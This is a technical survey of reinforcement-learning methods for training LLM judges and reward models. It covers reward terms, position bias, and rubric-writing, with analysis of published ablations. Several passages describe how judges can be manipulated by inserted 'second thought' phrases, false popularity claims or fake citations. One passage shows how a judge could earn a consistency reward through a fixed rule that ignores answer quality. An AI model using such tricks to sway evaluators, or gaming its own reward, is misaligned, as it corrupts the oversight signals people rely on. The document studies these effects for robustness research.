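| 8 and 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 7 and 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 5 and 8 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The format term keeps the scores in a form the program can parse. The relation term is by far the largest, and a judgment that picks the right winner always earns at least 3.5 more than one that picks the wrong winner. The absolute term pulls the scores towards GPT-4's scale, so that an 8 should mean roughly the same from one prompt to the next. The confidence term discourages scores that are too close together. If the label is 8 and 5, predictions of 9 and 5 or 7 and 5 both miss it by one point, but only the first has a gap of at least three.

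"Confidence" is not an accurate name for that last term. A wrong verdict receives −0.5 whether the judge scores the answers 6 and 7 or 1 and 10, and a tie of 6 and 6 also receives −0.5. A wider gap can add 0.2 to the reward when the verdict is right and doesn't reduce it when the verdict is wrong, so the judge has no incentive to give closer scores when it is uncertain.

The smaller terms have more influence than their size suggests, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If one group contains the four predictions in the table, the advantages are +0.75, +0.54, +0.43 and −1.72. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give similar advantages of +0.58 for each right verdict and −1.73 for the wrong one. Suppose instead that the fourth judgment also predicts 7 and 5, so that all four name the right winner. With 1/0 rewards, the judge would learn nothing from this pair. Under JudgeLRM's rule, the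 rewards are 4.2, 3.8, 3.6 and 3.6, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.24, and the advantages become +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training then pushes hard against two correct verdicts because their scores differ from GPT-4's by one point. The judge can therefore keep learning from easy pairs, but they teach it how GPT-4 assigns scores.

### Do the extra terms help?

Chen and colleagues tested this by removing the absolute and confidence terms. Well-formatted judgments then earned either 3.0 or −0.5, which is equivalent to earning 1 or 0, so the experiment in effect compares graded scores with a plain verdict reward. On PandaLM, the 7-billion-parameter judge's F1 fell from 75.05 to 70.36. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's calls of a given kind that are right) with recall (the share of cases of that kind that it finds).

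Agreement with the human labels fell less than F1, from 78.28% to 75.78%. That is about 25 of the roughly 1,000 comparisons, a difference that could be due to chance. F1 probably fell further because of ties, which make up about 10% of the test set. Without them, the full judge's F1 rises to 83.47. If the reported figure is an average over wins, losses and ties, then ties account for a third of its weight.

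The graded terms seem to help, though the evidence comes from one test set and doesn't show why. Matching GPT-4's scores may teach the judge something useful about quality, such as when two answers are equally good. Or the benefit may come from the extra training signal in groups that agree on the winner, in which case another source of variation might work just as well. Chen and colleagues removed both terms at once, so the separate effect of the confidence term is also unknown.

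Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding longer reasoning, with a bonus of 0.2 if the reasoning exceeded 120 tokens and a penalty of 1.0 if the output reached the maximum length. F1 fell to 71.34, entirely because recall dropped from 75.74 to 69.19. Agreement stayed at 78.28%, and precision rose from 74.90 to 75.81. They conclude that encouraging verbosity doesn't benefit judging, but the bonus apparently changed which kinds of cases the judge got wrong, perhaps including ties, without making it wrong more often.

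The 0.2 bonus for judgments longer than 120 tokens was a weak incentive. JudgeLRM's outputs grew longer during training even without it. Once every judgment in a group passes 120 tokens, they all receive the same bonus, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

### When a format reward matters

The same cancellation applies to format rewards. They affect training only while some outputs in a group are malformed.

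For its runs without a warm start, RM-R1 adds 1 point for correct formatting to 1 point for the correct answer. Suppose that three of seven judgments are right, three are wrong but well formatted, and one is so garbled that it has no readable verdict. The rewards are 2, 1 and 0:

| | Right | Wrong | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, answer reward only | +1.15 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Advantage, answer plus format | +1.02 | −0.41 | −1.84 |

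The format reward makes training penalize garbled output twice as strongly and wrong verdicts half as strongly. This may be a worthwhile tradeoff early in training, since a judge has to produce a readable verdict before anyone can correct it. Later, when every output is well formatted, they all earn the extra point, so it cancels out and only the correctness of the verdict affects training.

This would explain why format rewards made so little difference elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tried one in RM-R1's main recipe and found no significant change in performance. They argue that the judge had already learned to follow the format during the warm start, and they left the reward out. Whitehouse and colleagues also saw no noticeable improvement from a format reward in J1, which has no warm start but begins with instruction-tuned models.

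DeepSeek-GRM relies on the KL penalty to preserve the format. Liu and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 and found the largest to be the most stable. When the weight was too small, the judge tended to collapse on parts of the benchmarks, such as the chat pairs in RewardBench and the harmlessness pairs in RMB. A strong penalty does more than a format reward could, because it also limits changes in the judge's verdicts. That can be a drawback if the verdicts need to change, and other groups used much smaller weights. J1's smaller judge did best with a weight of 0.01, and Whitehouse and colleagues set the weight to zero for the larger one to encourage exploration.

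### J1's comparison of rewards

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter J1 with a negative reward for wrong verdicts and with a format reward. They report that both made the judge slightly worse. The last row of the following table comes from another of their experiments, in which the judge writes scores as well as a verdict but is rewarded only for the verdict.

| Variant of J1 (8B) | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
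|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for right, 0 for wrong | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 |
| With negative reward for wrong | 60.0 | 59.1 | 85.4 | 44.9 | 70.8 | 42.0 |
| With format reward | 60.2 | 58.3 | 85.6 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 49.3 |
| 1 and 0, judge also writes scores | 59.7 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 41.4 | 71.5 | 41.0 |

The negative reward shouldn't have changed anything if J1 divides advantages by the standard deviation and treats unreadable outputs the same as wrong verdicts. On RewardBench and both parts of PPE, the scores moved by 0.3 points or less. But the judge gained 2.9 points on JudgeBench and lost 6.3 on FollowBenchEval.

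Those two test sets are small, with 350 and 205 pairs, and the changes amount to a gain of 10 pairs and a loss of 13. If the two judges' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 points on JudgeBench and 4.9 on FollowBenchEval. Neither change is unusually large by that standard.

J1's 2.6-point drop on RM-Bench is harder to explain away. The evaluation uses about 4,000 comparisons, which would give a standard error of about 1 point if they were all independent. But they come from only about 1,300 items, so the real standard error is larger, possibly up to 1.7 points.

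Training also introduces chance. Two runs with the same reward sample different judgments and end with different weights, and a larger test set doesn't remove that variation. The last row of the table shows roughly how far scores can move when the reward stays the same. FollowBenchEval fell by 7.3 points, more than it did with the negative reward, though the change in the prompt may have caused some of the drop. Suspiciously, the default run also has the highest RM-Bench score of all eight variants of this judge in the paper's ablations. The other seven all score between 69.8 and 72.3, even though they change things as different as the prompt, the KL penalty and the form of the output. Perhaps every one of these changes does harm, but the default run may also have been lucky.

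The implementation could also affect the results. Whitehouse and colleagues don't specify what reward an unreadable output gets when wrong verdicts get −1. If it gets 0, the negative reward encourages the judge to avoid answering, as in the example of the five judgments. If their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the negative reward weakens the KL penalty. Their run without a KL penalty only partly fits this second explanation, because it also scored lower on RM-Bench (69.8) and slightly higher on JudgeBench (42.9), but its FollowBenchEval score stayed at 48.3. Several runs of each variant would show how much of this is noise. As it stands, J1's comparison gives no good reason to prefer 1/0 to +1/−1.

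### Ties, margins and calibrated confidence

Verdict rewards throw away information when the labels contain more than a winner. Later designs try to use it in various ways.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on a large language model from the online retailer Shopee, makes the smallest extension to RM-R1's reward by adding ties, so the judge has to predict "better", "worse" or "equal". This lowers the score for guessing from one half to one third. It also suits the judge's later job of comparing a new answer with a reference answer and giving a reward of 1 if the new one is at least as good. The report claims a significant gain over a baseline on Shopee's own test set, but attributes the gain to structured reasoning and the three-way verdict together.

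*MENLO* (2025), a project on judging how native-like answers sound in 47 languages, rewards the judge directly for its grades. The judge grades two answers and earns 1 point for each grade that matches the label exactly, or half a point if the grade is off by one. It earns another point for putting the two answers in the right order. It loses 1 point for a missing score and 0.2 for a formatting fault.

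*MENLO* gives accurate grades more weight, relative to correct order, than JudgeLRM does. Suppose the labels are 4 and 3. A judge that gives both answers a 3 misses the difference between them but earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A judge that grades them 2 and 1 has the right order but earns only 1.0, because both grades are two off. JudgeLRM's rule would never give the first judge a higher reward than the second. *MENLO*'s choice makes sense if the grades themselves will be used, while JudgeLRM's is safer if the judge only has to pick the better answer.

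A reward can also grow with the margin between the two answers. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model that writes the criteria for judging a reply in an empathetic conversation. A separate judge then scores the preferred and the rejected reply on each criterion. If the scores on criterion $i$ are $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$, that criterion contributes

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{s_i^+-s_i^-}{\tau}\right)$$

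to the reward, where $\tau$ sets the scale. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1 and flattens out for large differences. With $\tau=1$, a lead of one point is worth 0.76, a lead of two points 0.96, and a lead of four points hardly more. The full reward weights the criteria by importance and includes terms for format and for ranking the priorities correctly.

The flattening limits the influence of any single criterion. For example, if one of four equally weighted criteria favours the preferred reply by four points and the other three favour the rejected reply by one point each, the plain average of the differences is +0.25, and the criteria would be rewarded for picking the right reply. With tanh, the average is −0.32. This protects against one extreme score, but it also penalises a set of criteria in which one consideration rightly outweighs the rest, unless the weights reflect its importance.

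In contrast to JudgeLRM's confidence term, this reward has no target for the margin. Criteria that separate the two replies more sharply earn more, even if people found the choice close. A reward for calibrated confidence would have to make exaggeration costly. The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, does this. A judge would state a probability $c$ that its verdict is right and earn

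$$1-(o-c)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. If the judge is right 70% of the time on pairs of a certain kind, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 1.0 earns 0.70 and stating 0.5 earns 0.75. Under JudgeLRM's rule the same judge would lose nothing by showing full confidence whenever it was wrong.

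## How is a judge kept from favouring the answer shown first?

Position bias occurs when swapping the order of two answers changes which one a pairwise judge prefers. When Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the answers in PPE Correctness, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting model for the smaller J1, changed its preference on 44.1% of the pairs. Pan and colleagues note that the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

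Many judges favour the second answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) tests three models on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Swapping the order of the summaries affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons, and in 87% of these the model chose whichever summary came second both times. GPT-4o-mini did so in 83% of its 329 affected comparisons, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 48% of 142. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first answer's share of wins departs from one half. The difference ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. This measures only the net bias, so a judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on equally many others would score zero.

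### Why a reward for one order doesn't remove the bias

Suppose a judge can't tell which of two answers is better and names the first with probability $p$. If the better answer comes first in half of the training pairs, the judge's expected reward is

$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12$$

whatever the value of $p$. Always naming the first answer earns as much as tossing a coin. If the judge has to be right in both orders, and its two verdicts are independent, the expected reward becomes $p(1-p)$:

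| Probability of naming the first answer | Reward for one order | Reward only if right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |

GRPO makes a bias toward the first answer harder to correct. If a judge always picks the first answer, all its verdicts within a group are the same, so every advantage is zero. Adding the swapped pair as a separate example doesn't help, because the verdicts in that group are also all the same.

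Accuracy in a single order can hide position bias. On PPE Correctness, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets only 30.2% of pairs right in both orders, not far above the 25% expected from guessing independently each time, even though it gets 54.7% right in one order and 54.1% in the other.

JudgeLRM instructs the judge in its prompt to avoid bias from order, but its reward has no term for consistency. Chen and colleagues found that training raised the share of JudgeLM pairs with the same outcome in both orders from 77.1% to 84.5%. Verdicts that favoured the first position fell from 13.0% to 5.4%, while those that favoured the second stayed at about 10%. The judge's net lean therefore went from 3.0 points toward the first position to 4.7 points toward the second.

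Order bias can be greater on harder pairs. On ReasoningJudgeBench, a benchmark of 1,483 pairs built by Xu and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 chooses the same answer in both orders 66.4% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was not trained as a judge, does so 68.6% of the time, and random choice would do so 50% of the time. Xu and colleagues interpret this inconsistency as a sign that judges are guessing.

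### Training on both orders

J1 puts both orders of each pair of answers into the same training batch. In one version, the judge still gets a separate reward for each judgment. In another, it gets a reward of 1 only if it is right in both orders, which Whitehouse and colleagues call a verdict consistency reward.

The table below breaks down results on PPE Correctness. The first column gives reported figures, and the others are derived from the reported accuracy in each answer order.

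| Pairwise judge (8B) | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Right in neither | Average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% | 54.4% |
| J1, one random order per pair | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% | 58.0% |
| J1, both orders | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% | 58.8% |
| J1, both orders with consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% | 58.3% |

Showing the judge the answers in both orders made little difference on JudgeBench. Position-consistent accuracy rose from 36.6% to 42.0%, a gain of only 19 pairs.

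The consistency reward had a clearer effect. It made the judge's verdicts more consistent across the two orders, but it didn't make the judge better at finding the right answer. On PPE Correctness, position-consistent accuracy (the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders) rose by 4.8 points, while accuracy in the original order went from 59.2% to 58.4%. The table shows that the share judged wrongly in both orders also rose, by 5.8 points, while the share judged correctly in only one order fell.

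If the reward requires a correct verdict in both orders, a judge that guesses independently each time on a pair it can't assess earns the reward a quarter of the time. A fixed rule that ignores the order, such as always naming the longer answer, earns it half the time if length is unrelated to the label. The judge can therefore gain from adopting such a rule even if the rule picks the right answer no more often than chance.

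Whether this is an improvement depends on how people use the judge. If they run it once per pair, its verdict depends less on the arbitrary order of the answers. If they run it in both orders, they can treat a change of preference as a warning, but the consistency reward makes that warning rarer. When the judge trained without this reward prefers the same answer in both orders, it is right 65% of the time. With the reward, it is right only 62% of the time, but it prefers the same answer in both orders on a larger share of pairs.

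The consistency reward is also harder to earn. A judge that is right 60% of the time in each order, independently, is right in both only 36% of the time. If the judge always picks the first answer, every judgment earns zero and GRPO again has nothing to reinforce, so the reward can correct the bias only on pairs where the judge sometimes picks the better answer in both orders.

### Comparing the two orders with each other

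J4R takes a different approach, which Xu and colleagues call Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO). It treats two inputs as equivalent if they differ only in ways that shouldn't affect the decision. For a judge, these inputs are the two orders of a pair. J4R samples 16 judgments for each order and compares every judgment both with its own subgroup of 16 and with all 32. If $R_{i,\ell}$ is the reward of judgment $i$ in order $\ell$, its advantage is

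$$\hat A_{i,\ell}=\frac{R_{i,\ell}-\operatorname{mean}(R_{\text{all}})}{\operatorname{std}(R_{\text{all}})}+\frac{R_{i,\ell}-\operatorname{mean}(R_{\ell})}{\operatorname{std}(R_{\ell})}$$

The first term compares the judgment with both orders together, and the second compares it with its own order. Each update still uses the order the judge saw, because the correct letter is A in one order and B in the other.

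Consider a judge that leans towards the first answer. It is right in 12 of 16 judgments when the better answer comes first, but in only 4 of 16 when it comes second. With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages are:

| | Right, better answer first | Wrong, better answer first | Right, better answer second | Wrong, better answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own order only | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
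| Both orders together | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Sum (EIS-GRPO) | +1.58 | −2.73 | +2.73 | −1.58 |

The rare correct judgments in the difficult order get the strongest encouragement. If the judge always names the first answer, the own-order term is zero everywhere, but the combined term gives +1 to all 16 correct judgments and −1 to all 16 wrong ones. Training then pushes the judge away from naming the first answer when that answer is wrong, whereas ordinary GRPO and J1's consistency reward would give it nothing to learn from in this case. However, EIS-GRPO gives no bonus for being right in both orders, because each judgment's reward depends only on its own verdict and format.

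Xu and colleagues compared this method with several others, all starting from CompassJudger-7B. The table gives their results on ReasoningJudgeBench. The last column assumes that when a judge chooses different answers in the two orders, it is right in one of them.

| Training | Right in both orders | Same choice in both orders | Average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 68.6% | 53.4% |
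| GRPO, one order per pair, balanced labels | 41.3% | 75.5% | 53.6% |
| GRPO, both orders, separate groups of 16 | 38.8% | 71.6% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, both orders, separate groups of 32 | 42.0% | 78.0% | 53.0% |
| 16 + 16 judgments, combined term only | 38.0% | 68.6% | 53.7% |
| 16 + 16 judgments, both terms (J4R) | 45.0% | 80.5% | 54.8% |

J4R is most closely comparable to training with separate groups of 16, which uses as many judgments per pair and takes the same training time. J4R's position-consistent accuracy is 6.2 points higher, and on JudgeBench it leads by 5.7 points, 56.9% against 51.1%. Using the combined term alone brought almost no improvement. Xu and colleagues explain that a correct judgment in the more difficult order of the answers then gets too little credit, because it is compared with many correct judgments in the easier order.

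As with J1, most of J4R's gain comes from consistency. The share of pairs it judges correctly in both orders is 7.4 points higher than the starting model's, but its average accuracy is only about 1.4 points higher.

Position-consistent accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench also varied with the total number of judgments. It was about 41% with 16 or 24, no better than ordinary GRPO with balanced labels, but 45.0% with 32 and 44.7% with 64. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to stronger contrasts between the two orders, though repeated runs would be needed to rule out luck.

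Across PPE, JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench, J4R raised CompassJudger-7B's position-consistent accuracy from 43.6% to 50.4% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 35.9% to 46.0%. GPT-4o scored 47.2%, and the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 51.8%.

### Scoring each answer on its own

A pointwise judge can't favour a position because it sees only one answer at a time. J1 trains such a judge using only preference pairs, rewarding both judgments if the better answer gets the higher score and neither if the scores tie.

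The reward doesn't depend on how high the two scores are, so 3 and 2 earn as much as 9 and 8, and the label doesn't teach the judge what an 8 means. The reward for each score also depends on the score the judge gives the other answer, which it can't see. A sensible 7 for a good answer earns nothing if the judge has given the bad one an 8.

This format produced J1's highest position-consistent accuracy on PPE Correctness:

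| Judge | Right in both orders, or higher score for the better answer | Right in one order, or tied scores | Accuracy if the middle column counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 8B, pairwise | 30.2% | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| Untrained Llama 8B, pointwise | 42.9% | 25.1% | 55.5% |
| J1 8B, pairwise with consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.8% | 58.3% |
| J1 8B, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| J1 70B, pairwise | 61.2% | 22.8% | 72.6% |
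| J1 70B, pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

Much of the difference comes from the format. Before training, the pointwise version of Llama was already 12.7 points ahead of the pairwise one. Training then added 10.9 points to the pointwise score, while pairwise training with the consistency reward added 13.7.

The last column suggests that neither format is much better at recognising the right answer. If a coin toss settled every tie, the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge would be right 58.5% of the time, about the same as the pairwise judges when they see each pair in only one order. The pointwise judge scores higher on position-consistent accuracy because it ties less often than the pairwise judges change their verdicts when the answers are swapped. At 70 billion parameters, both formats score 60.0% on JudgeBench. The pairwise judge of that size was trained on both orders but without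 the consistency reward, so the comparison may understate what pairwise training can achieve.

Ties reduce accuracy more when both answers are acceptable. On the votes of Chatbot Arena users, the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge scores 50.6%, against 66.3% for the pairwise one. Ties probably cause most of the gap, since averaging 32 scores for each answer makes ties rarer and raises the pointwise judge's result to 65.1%.

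A pointwise judge also can't compare answers directly. In the number-base problem that J4R judged, a judge that sees both solutions can look for where they differ, while a pointwise judge has to notice a missing base without that help. Xu and colleagues argue that a second answer gives the judge a reference point, and that people also find it easier to compare things than to rate them one at a time. J1's results fit this argument, because the pairwise judge that writes scores rates the better and worse answers further apart than the pointwise judge does.

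With many answers, though, pointwise judging is far cheaper. Rating 16 answers takes 16 judgments, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 240.

### Length, style and text that looks like reasoning

None of these remedies addresses bias towards a feature of the answer itself, such as its length. A judge that always prefers the longer answer picks the same one in either order, and a pointwise judge can still give longer answers higher scores. J1's prompts for pairwise judging tell the judge not to favour an answer for its length, but the rewards include no term for length.

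Some indirect evidence suggests that training on correct verdicts helps. On RM-Bench, which partly tests resistance to style, J1 raised the smaller Llama's score from 54.0% to 73.4% and the larger one's from 69.5% to 82.7%. A version of the smaller Llama that had learned general reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's output reached 69.3%, so training as a judge may not be necessary for much of that gain. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also reports that judges give more consistent verdicts with a thinking mode than without, including when the answers vary in length or the judge is told that a majority prefers one of them.

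Reasoning can also change which position a judge favours. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested general reasoning models that had no special training as judges. On one set of preference pairs, DeepSeek-R1 chose the better answer 85% of the time when it came second, but only 60% when it came first. Llama-3.3-70B favoured the first answer, choosing the better one 65% of the time when it came second and 90% when it came first. A version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 72% and 61%, so its bias was smaller but favoured the second answer.

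Wang and colleagues suspected that these models treat the first answer as a draft and the second as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted a phrase between the answers in which the writer seems to pause and think again. This strengthened the preference for the later answer, an effect they call superficial reflection bias. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, showed a similar pattern, so the cause may be DeepSeek's training data rather than reasoning. Some versions of RM-R1 start from models that were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and could have the same bias.

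Claims about popularity also affected the same models' judgements. Adding a false statement to the prompt that most people favoured the worse answer reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on that set from 73% to 37%, but GPT-4o's only from 76% to 65%. Such claims generally reduced accuracy much less on multiple-choice questions with factual answers.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, use reinforcement learning to counter such biases directly. They call it a mistake when a judge misses a false statement, and a bias when the judge changes its verdict because the false statement comes with an invented citation. Their benchmark covers 12 biases, including length, attractive formatting, confident tone, flattery, position and superficial reflection. It counts only pairs that the judge got right before the researchers added the distracting feature.

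For training, they write rejected answers that have one of these features, so the judge loses reward if it favours an answer because of that feature. They report that this reduces the biases while largely preserving general judging ability. The data need some balance, however, because if citations appeared only in rejected answers, a judge could earn full reward by marking down every answer with a citation, including those whose sources are real.

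## Does it help if the judge writes its own criteria first?

A verdict reward indicates which answer won, but not what a good answer to the particular request needs. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 try to address this by having the judge write criteria for each request before it evaluates the answers. The reward still depends only on the verdict, so nobody checks the criteria. The available evidence suggests that writing criteria helps somewhat, mainly on chat and safety. For problems with a right answer, having the judge solve the problem seems to help more.

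### Principles in DeepSeek-GRM

In earlier methods such as Constitutional AI, people wrote a fixed list of principles for a model to follow. Liu and colleagues have the judge write principles for each query, and call the method Self-Principled Critique Tuning. The judge outputs criteria with percentage weights, an analysis of the answers, and a score from 1 to 10 for each answer.

The prompt gives the judge four general criteria (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance), describes what earns a high, middling or low score on each, and asks it to add criteria specific to the query.

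In one example, a student asks for a review of behavioural neuroscience with explanations "in analogy or metaphors". The judge gives 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage of the subject, 20% to clarity and 20% to engagement. It rates both answers as thorough and clear but rates the second one's analogies higher, scoring the answers 8 and 9 respectively. The second answer is also labelled as the better one, but a scalar reward model from the same project scored the first higher.

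In symbols, the judge first draws principles $p_1,\dots,p_m$ for a query $x$ with answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and then writes a critique $C$ that ends in the scores:

$$\{p_i\}_{i=1}^m\sim p_\theta\big(x,\{y_i\}_{i=1}^n\big),\qquad C\sim r_\theta\big(x,\{y_i\}_{i=1}^n,\{p_i\}_{i=1}^m\big)$$

$p_\theta$ and $r_\theta$ are the same network, and all tokens in an output share one advantage, so training changes the principles and the critique together.

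Two details limit how much the principles can control the result. The judge sees the answers before it writes the principles, so it can write principles that suit an answer it was already likely to score highly. Also, no program applies the weights, so if the judge gives a principle a weight of 30% and later gives an answer an 8, the 8 need not be a weighted average.

### Rubrics and task types in RM-R1

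The prompt for RM-R1's instruction-tuned versions asks for a different procedure depending on the task. Chen and colleagues call it a chain of rubrics:

1. The judge classifies the task as "Reasoning" or "Chat". Reasoning covers mathematics, code and anything that needs domain knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat covers open conversation, simple factual questions, rewriting and safety.
2. For a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem itself and then compares both answers with its own solution.
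3. For a chat task, the judge writes a rubric, gives each item a weight, and justifies its choices. It then compares the answers item by item.
4. In both cases, it quotes or summarises the answers as evidence and ends with a verdict.

The judge makes the classification itself, and the reward doesn't depend on whether it is correct. A judge that calls a mathematics problem "Chat" loses no reward if it still names the right answer.

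The sickle-cell question illustrates the chat procedure. Chen and colleagues gave it to two 14-billion-parameter judges, RM-R1 and a version trained with reinforcement learning without a warm start. Both classified the question as chat and wrote a rubric.

| | Judge without a warm start | RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Relevance 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity and organisation 30% | Accuracy 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity and organisation 20%, helpfulness 10% |
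| On answer A (bare list) | Relevant, wide-ranging and clearly organised | Includes symptoms that are not typical; gives no context |
| On answer B (explained list) | Relevant, but less organised and perhaps too long | More accurate, with explanations and advice |
| Verdict | A | B, as in the label |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the rubrics. The first judge's rubric left out accuracy, which matters most in a medical question. They credit the warm start with teaching RM-R1 to include it.

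But the rubrics can't explain everything. Both judges use clarity and organisation as a criterion, yet they disagree about which answer does better on it. RM-R1 also puts B ahead on all four of its criteria, so B would have won under any set of weights. How the judge read the answers seems to have changed at least as much as the standard it set.

Including accuracy as a criterion also helps only if the judge can correctly identify factual errors. RM-R1 criticizes answer A for mentioning "vision loss", but sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and impair sight. Part of its argument is therefore doubtful, even though its verdict matches the label.

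### What the judges lose without criteria

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM without the step in which it writes principles:

| DeepSeek-GRM (27B) | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With principles | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Without principles | 82.0 | 62.8 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 67.5 |

The score falls on all four benchmarks, which are large enough that the chance selection of test questions probably doesn't explain the drop. Differences between training runs could still explain part of it. The larger problem is that a judge without principles also writes less before it scores. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with a judge that writes an equal amount of some other kind of reasoning, so the 2.4 points may come from the principles or from the extra reasoning.

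RM-R1's experiment comes closer to separating the two. Chen and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three different prompts, each time without a warm start. The first prompt requires the judge to compare the answers and explain itself before giving a verdict, but doesn't mention criteria. The second requires a weighted rubric for every task, and the third adds the classification. The table gives accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench.

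| Judge (32B) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, free comparison | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With rubrics and task classification | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |

Reinforcement learning with a free comparison raises the average by 3.7 points. Rubrics add 0.6 points and classification another 0.7. The standard error of each average is about 0.65 points, so neither of the last two gains is clearly distinguishable from chance. Because every judge answers the same questions, the differences between judges are somewhat more precise than that figure suggests.

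The gains are where one would expect. Rubrics raised the hard chat and safety scores by about a point each but did not improve reasoning. Classification raised the reasoning score by 2.1 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. The second prompt required the judge to write a rubric even for a math problem, while under the third the judge solved the problem instead.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why a solution can help a judge more than a rubric. When they gave DeepSeek-GRM the known answer to each question in PPE Correctness, its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6% overall and from 68.8% to 97.5% on the mathematics questions. RM-R1 has to produce its own solution, so a similar gain is likely only on problems it can solve. On IFEval, the part of the benchmark that tests whether an answer follows its instructions, DeepSeek-GRM reached only 75.9% with the known answer.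 Many different answers are acceptable on that task, so a list of requirements may be more useful than a known answer.

### J1's two prompts

Whitehouse and colleagues compared two prompts for training the 8-billion-parameter J1. With the default prompt, the judge must think between two markers before giving its verdict. The other prompt, modelled on EvalPlanner, requires the judge to write an evaluation plan first and then follow it step by step.

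| J1 (8B) | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free thinking | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 |
| Plan, then execution | 59.1 | 58.9 | 85.8 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 50.2 |

Neither prompt is better overall. The averages over the six columns are 61.5 and 61.7, and the plan's two clear gains are on the smallest test sets.

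Both judges in the table were asked for criteria, so this result doesn't show that criteria don't matter. Whitehouse and colleagues describe J1 as learning to outline criteria, but the default prompt explicitly tells the judge to include them, along with a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer. The judges differ in whether they must write the criteria first, in a separate section, and then follow them for the rest of the judgment. That requirement apparently makes little difference. A judge without such a plan can also revise its standard when it notices something in an answer, and Whitehouse and colleagues report that the free-thinking judge produced the richer reasoning, including second looks at whether an answer was correct.

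### Do the criteria do the work?

Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues tested this by holding the judge fixed and changing the criteria it received. They had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for each test question, and kept the principles that led to scores agreeing with the label. They then gave these filtered principles to GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B. After training, they repeated the test with principles written by DeepSeek-GRM.

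| Model that judges | Source of the principles | RewardBench, hard chat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Itself | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-GRM | 78.1 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Itself | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | GPT-4o, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Itself | 78.3 | 59.8 |
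| DeepSeek-GRM | GPT-4o, filtered | 77.0 | 58.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-generated principles help a lot when filtered but barely help otherwise. GPT-4o's results fit this, since its own unfiltered principles changed nothing. But Gemma gained 4.9 points on hard chat from unfiltered principles. A weaker judge may benefit simply from having to think about what the question requires.

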